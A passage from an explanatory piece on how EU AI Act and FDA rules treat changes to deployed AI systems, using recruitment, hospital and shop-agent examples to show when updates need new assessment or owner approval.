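The earlier European date applies to uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and the later one to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under these rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. This could give some companies a reason to leave an old design alone when they should improve it.

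The FDA's model is more useful for a deployer writing its own plan, because it requires a method for testing each change. The European definition leaves more to interpretation. In Schnurr's example, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system. Whether this is a substantial modification depends on whether the original assessment anticipated it, so providers have a reason to define the assessment broadly. Changing the score a candidate needs to be shortlisted could also alter the risks, even if the code and training data stay the same. Schnurr recommends that regulators publish examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications.

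The shop's agent is probably not a high-risk system, since it only deals with orders, but the shop can borrow the idea. Its plan could let the engineers switch to a newer version of the same model without asking the owner, provided the new version passes every safety test and a replay of 10,000 tasks shows a failure rate below 0.6%. The plan would not cover raising the refund limit to 200 euros, so that change would need the owner's approval.

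A change declared in advance can still cause problems in another system. In Schnurr's hospital, the update to the risk ratings was part of a declared plan and probably required no new assessment, yet it made the other system's thresholds out of date. If the shop's accounting software uses the agent's refund notes to look for fraud, the plan should require the engineers to test that software too before they switch models.
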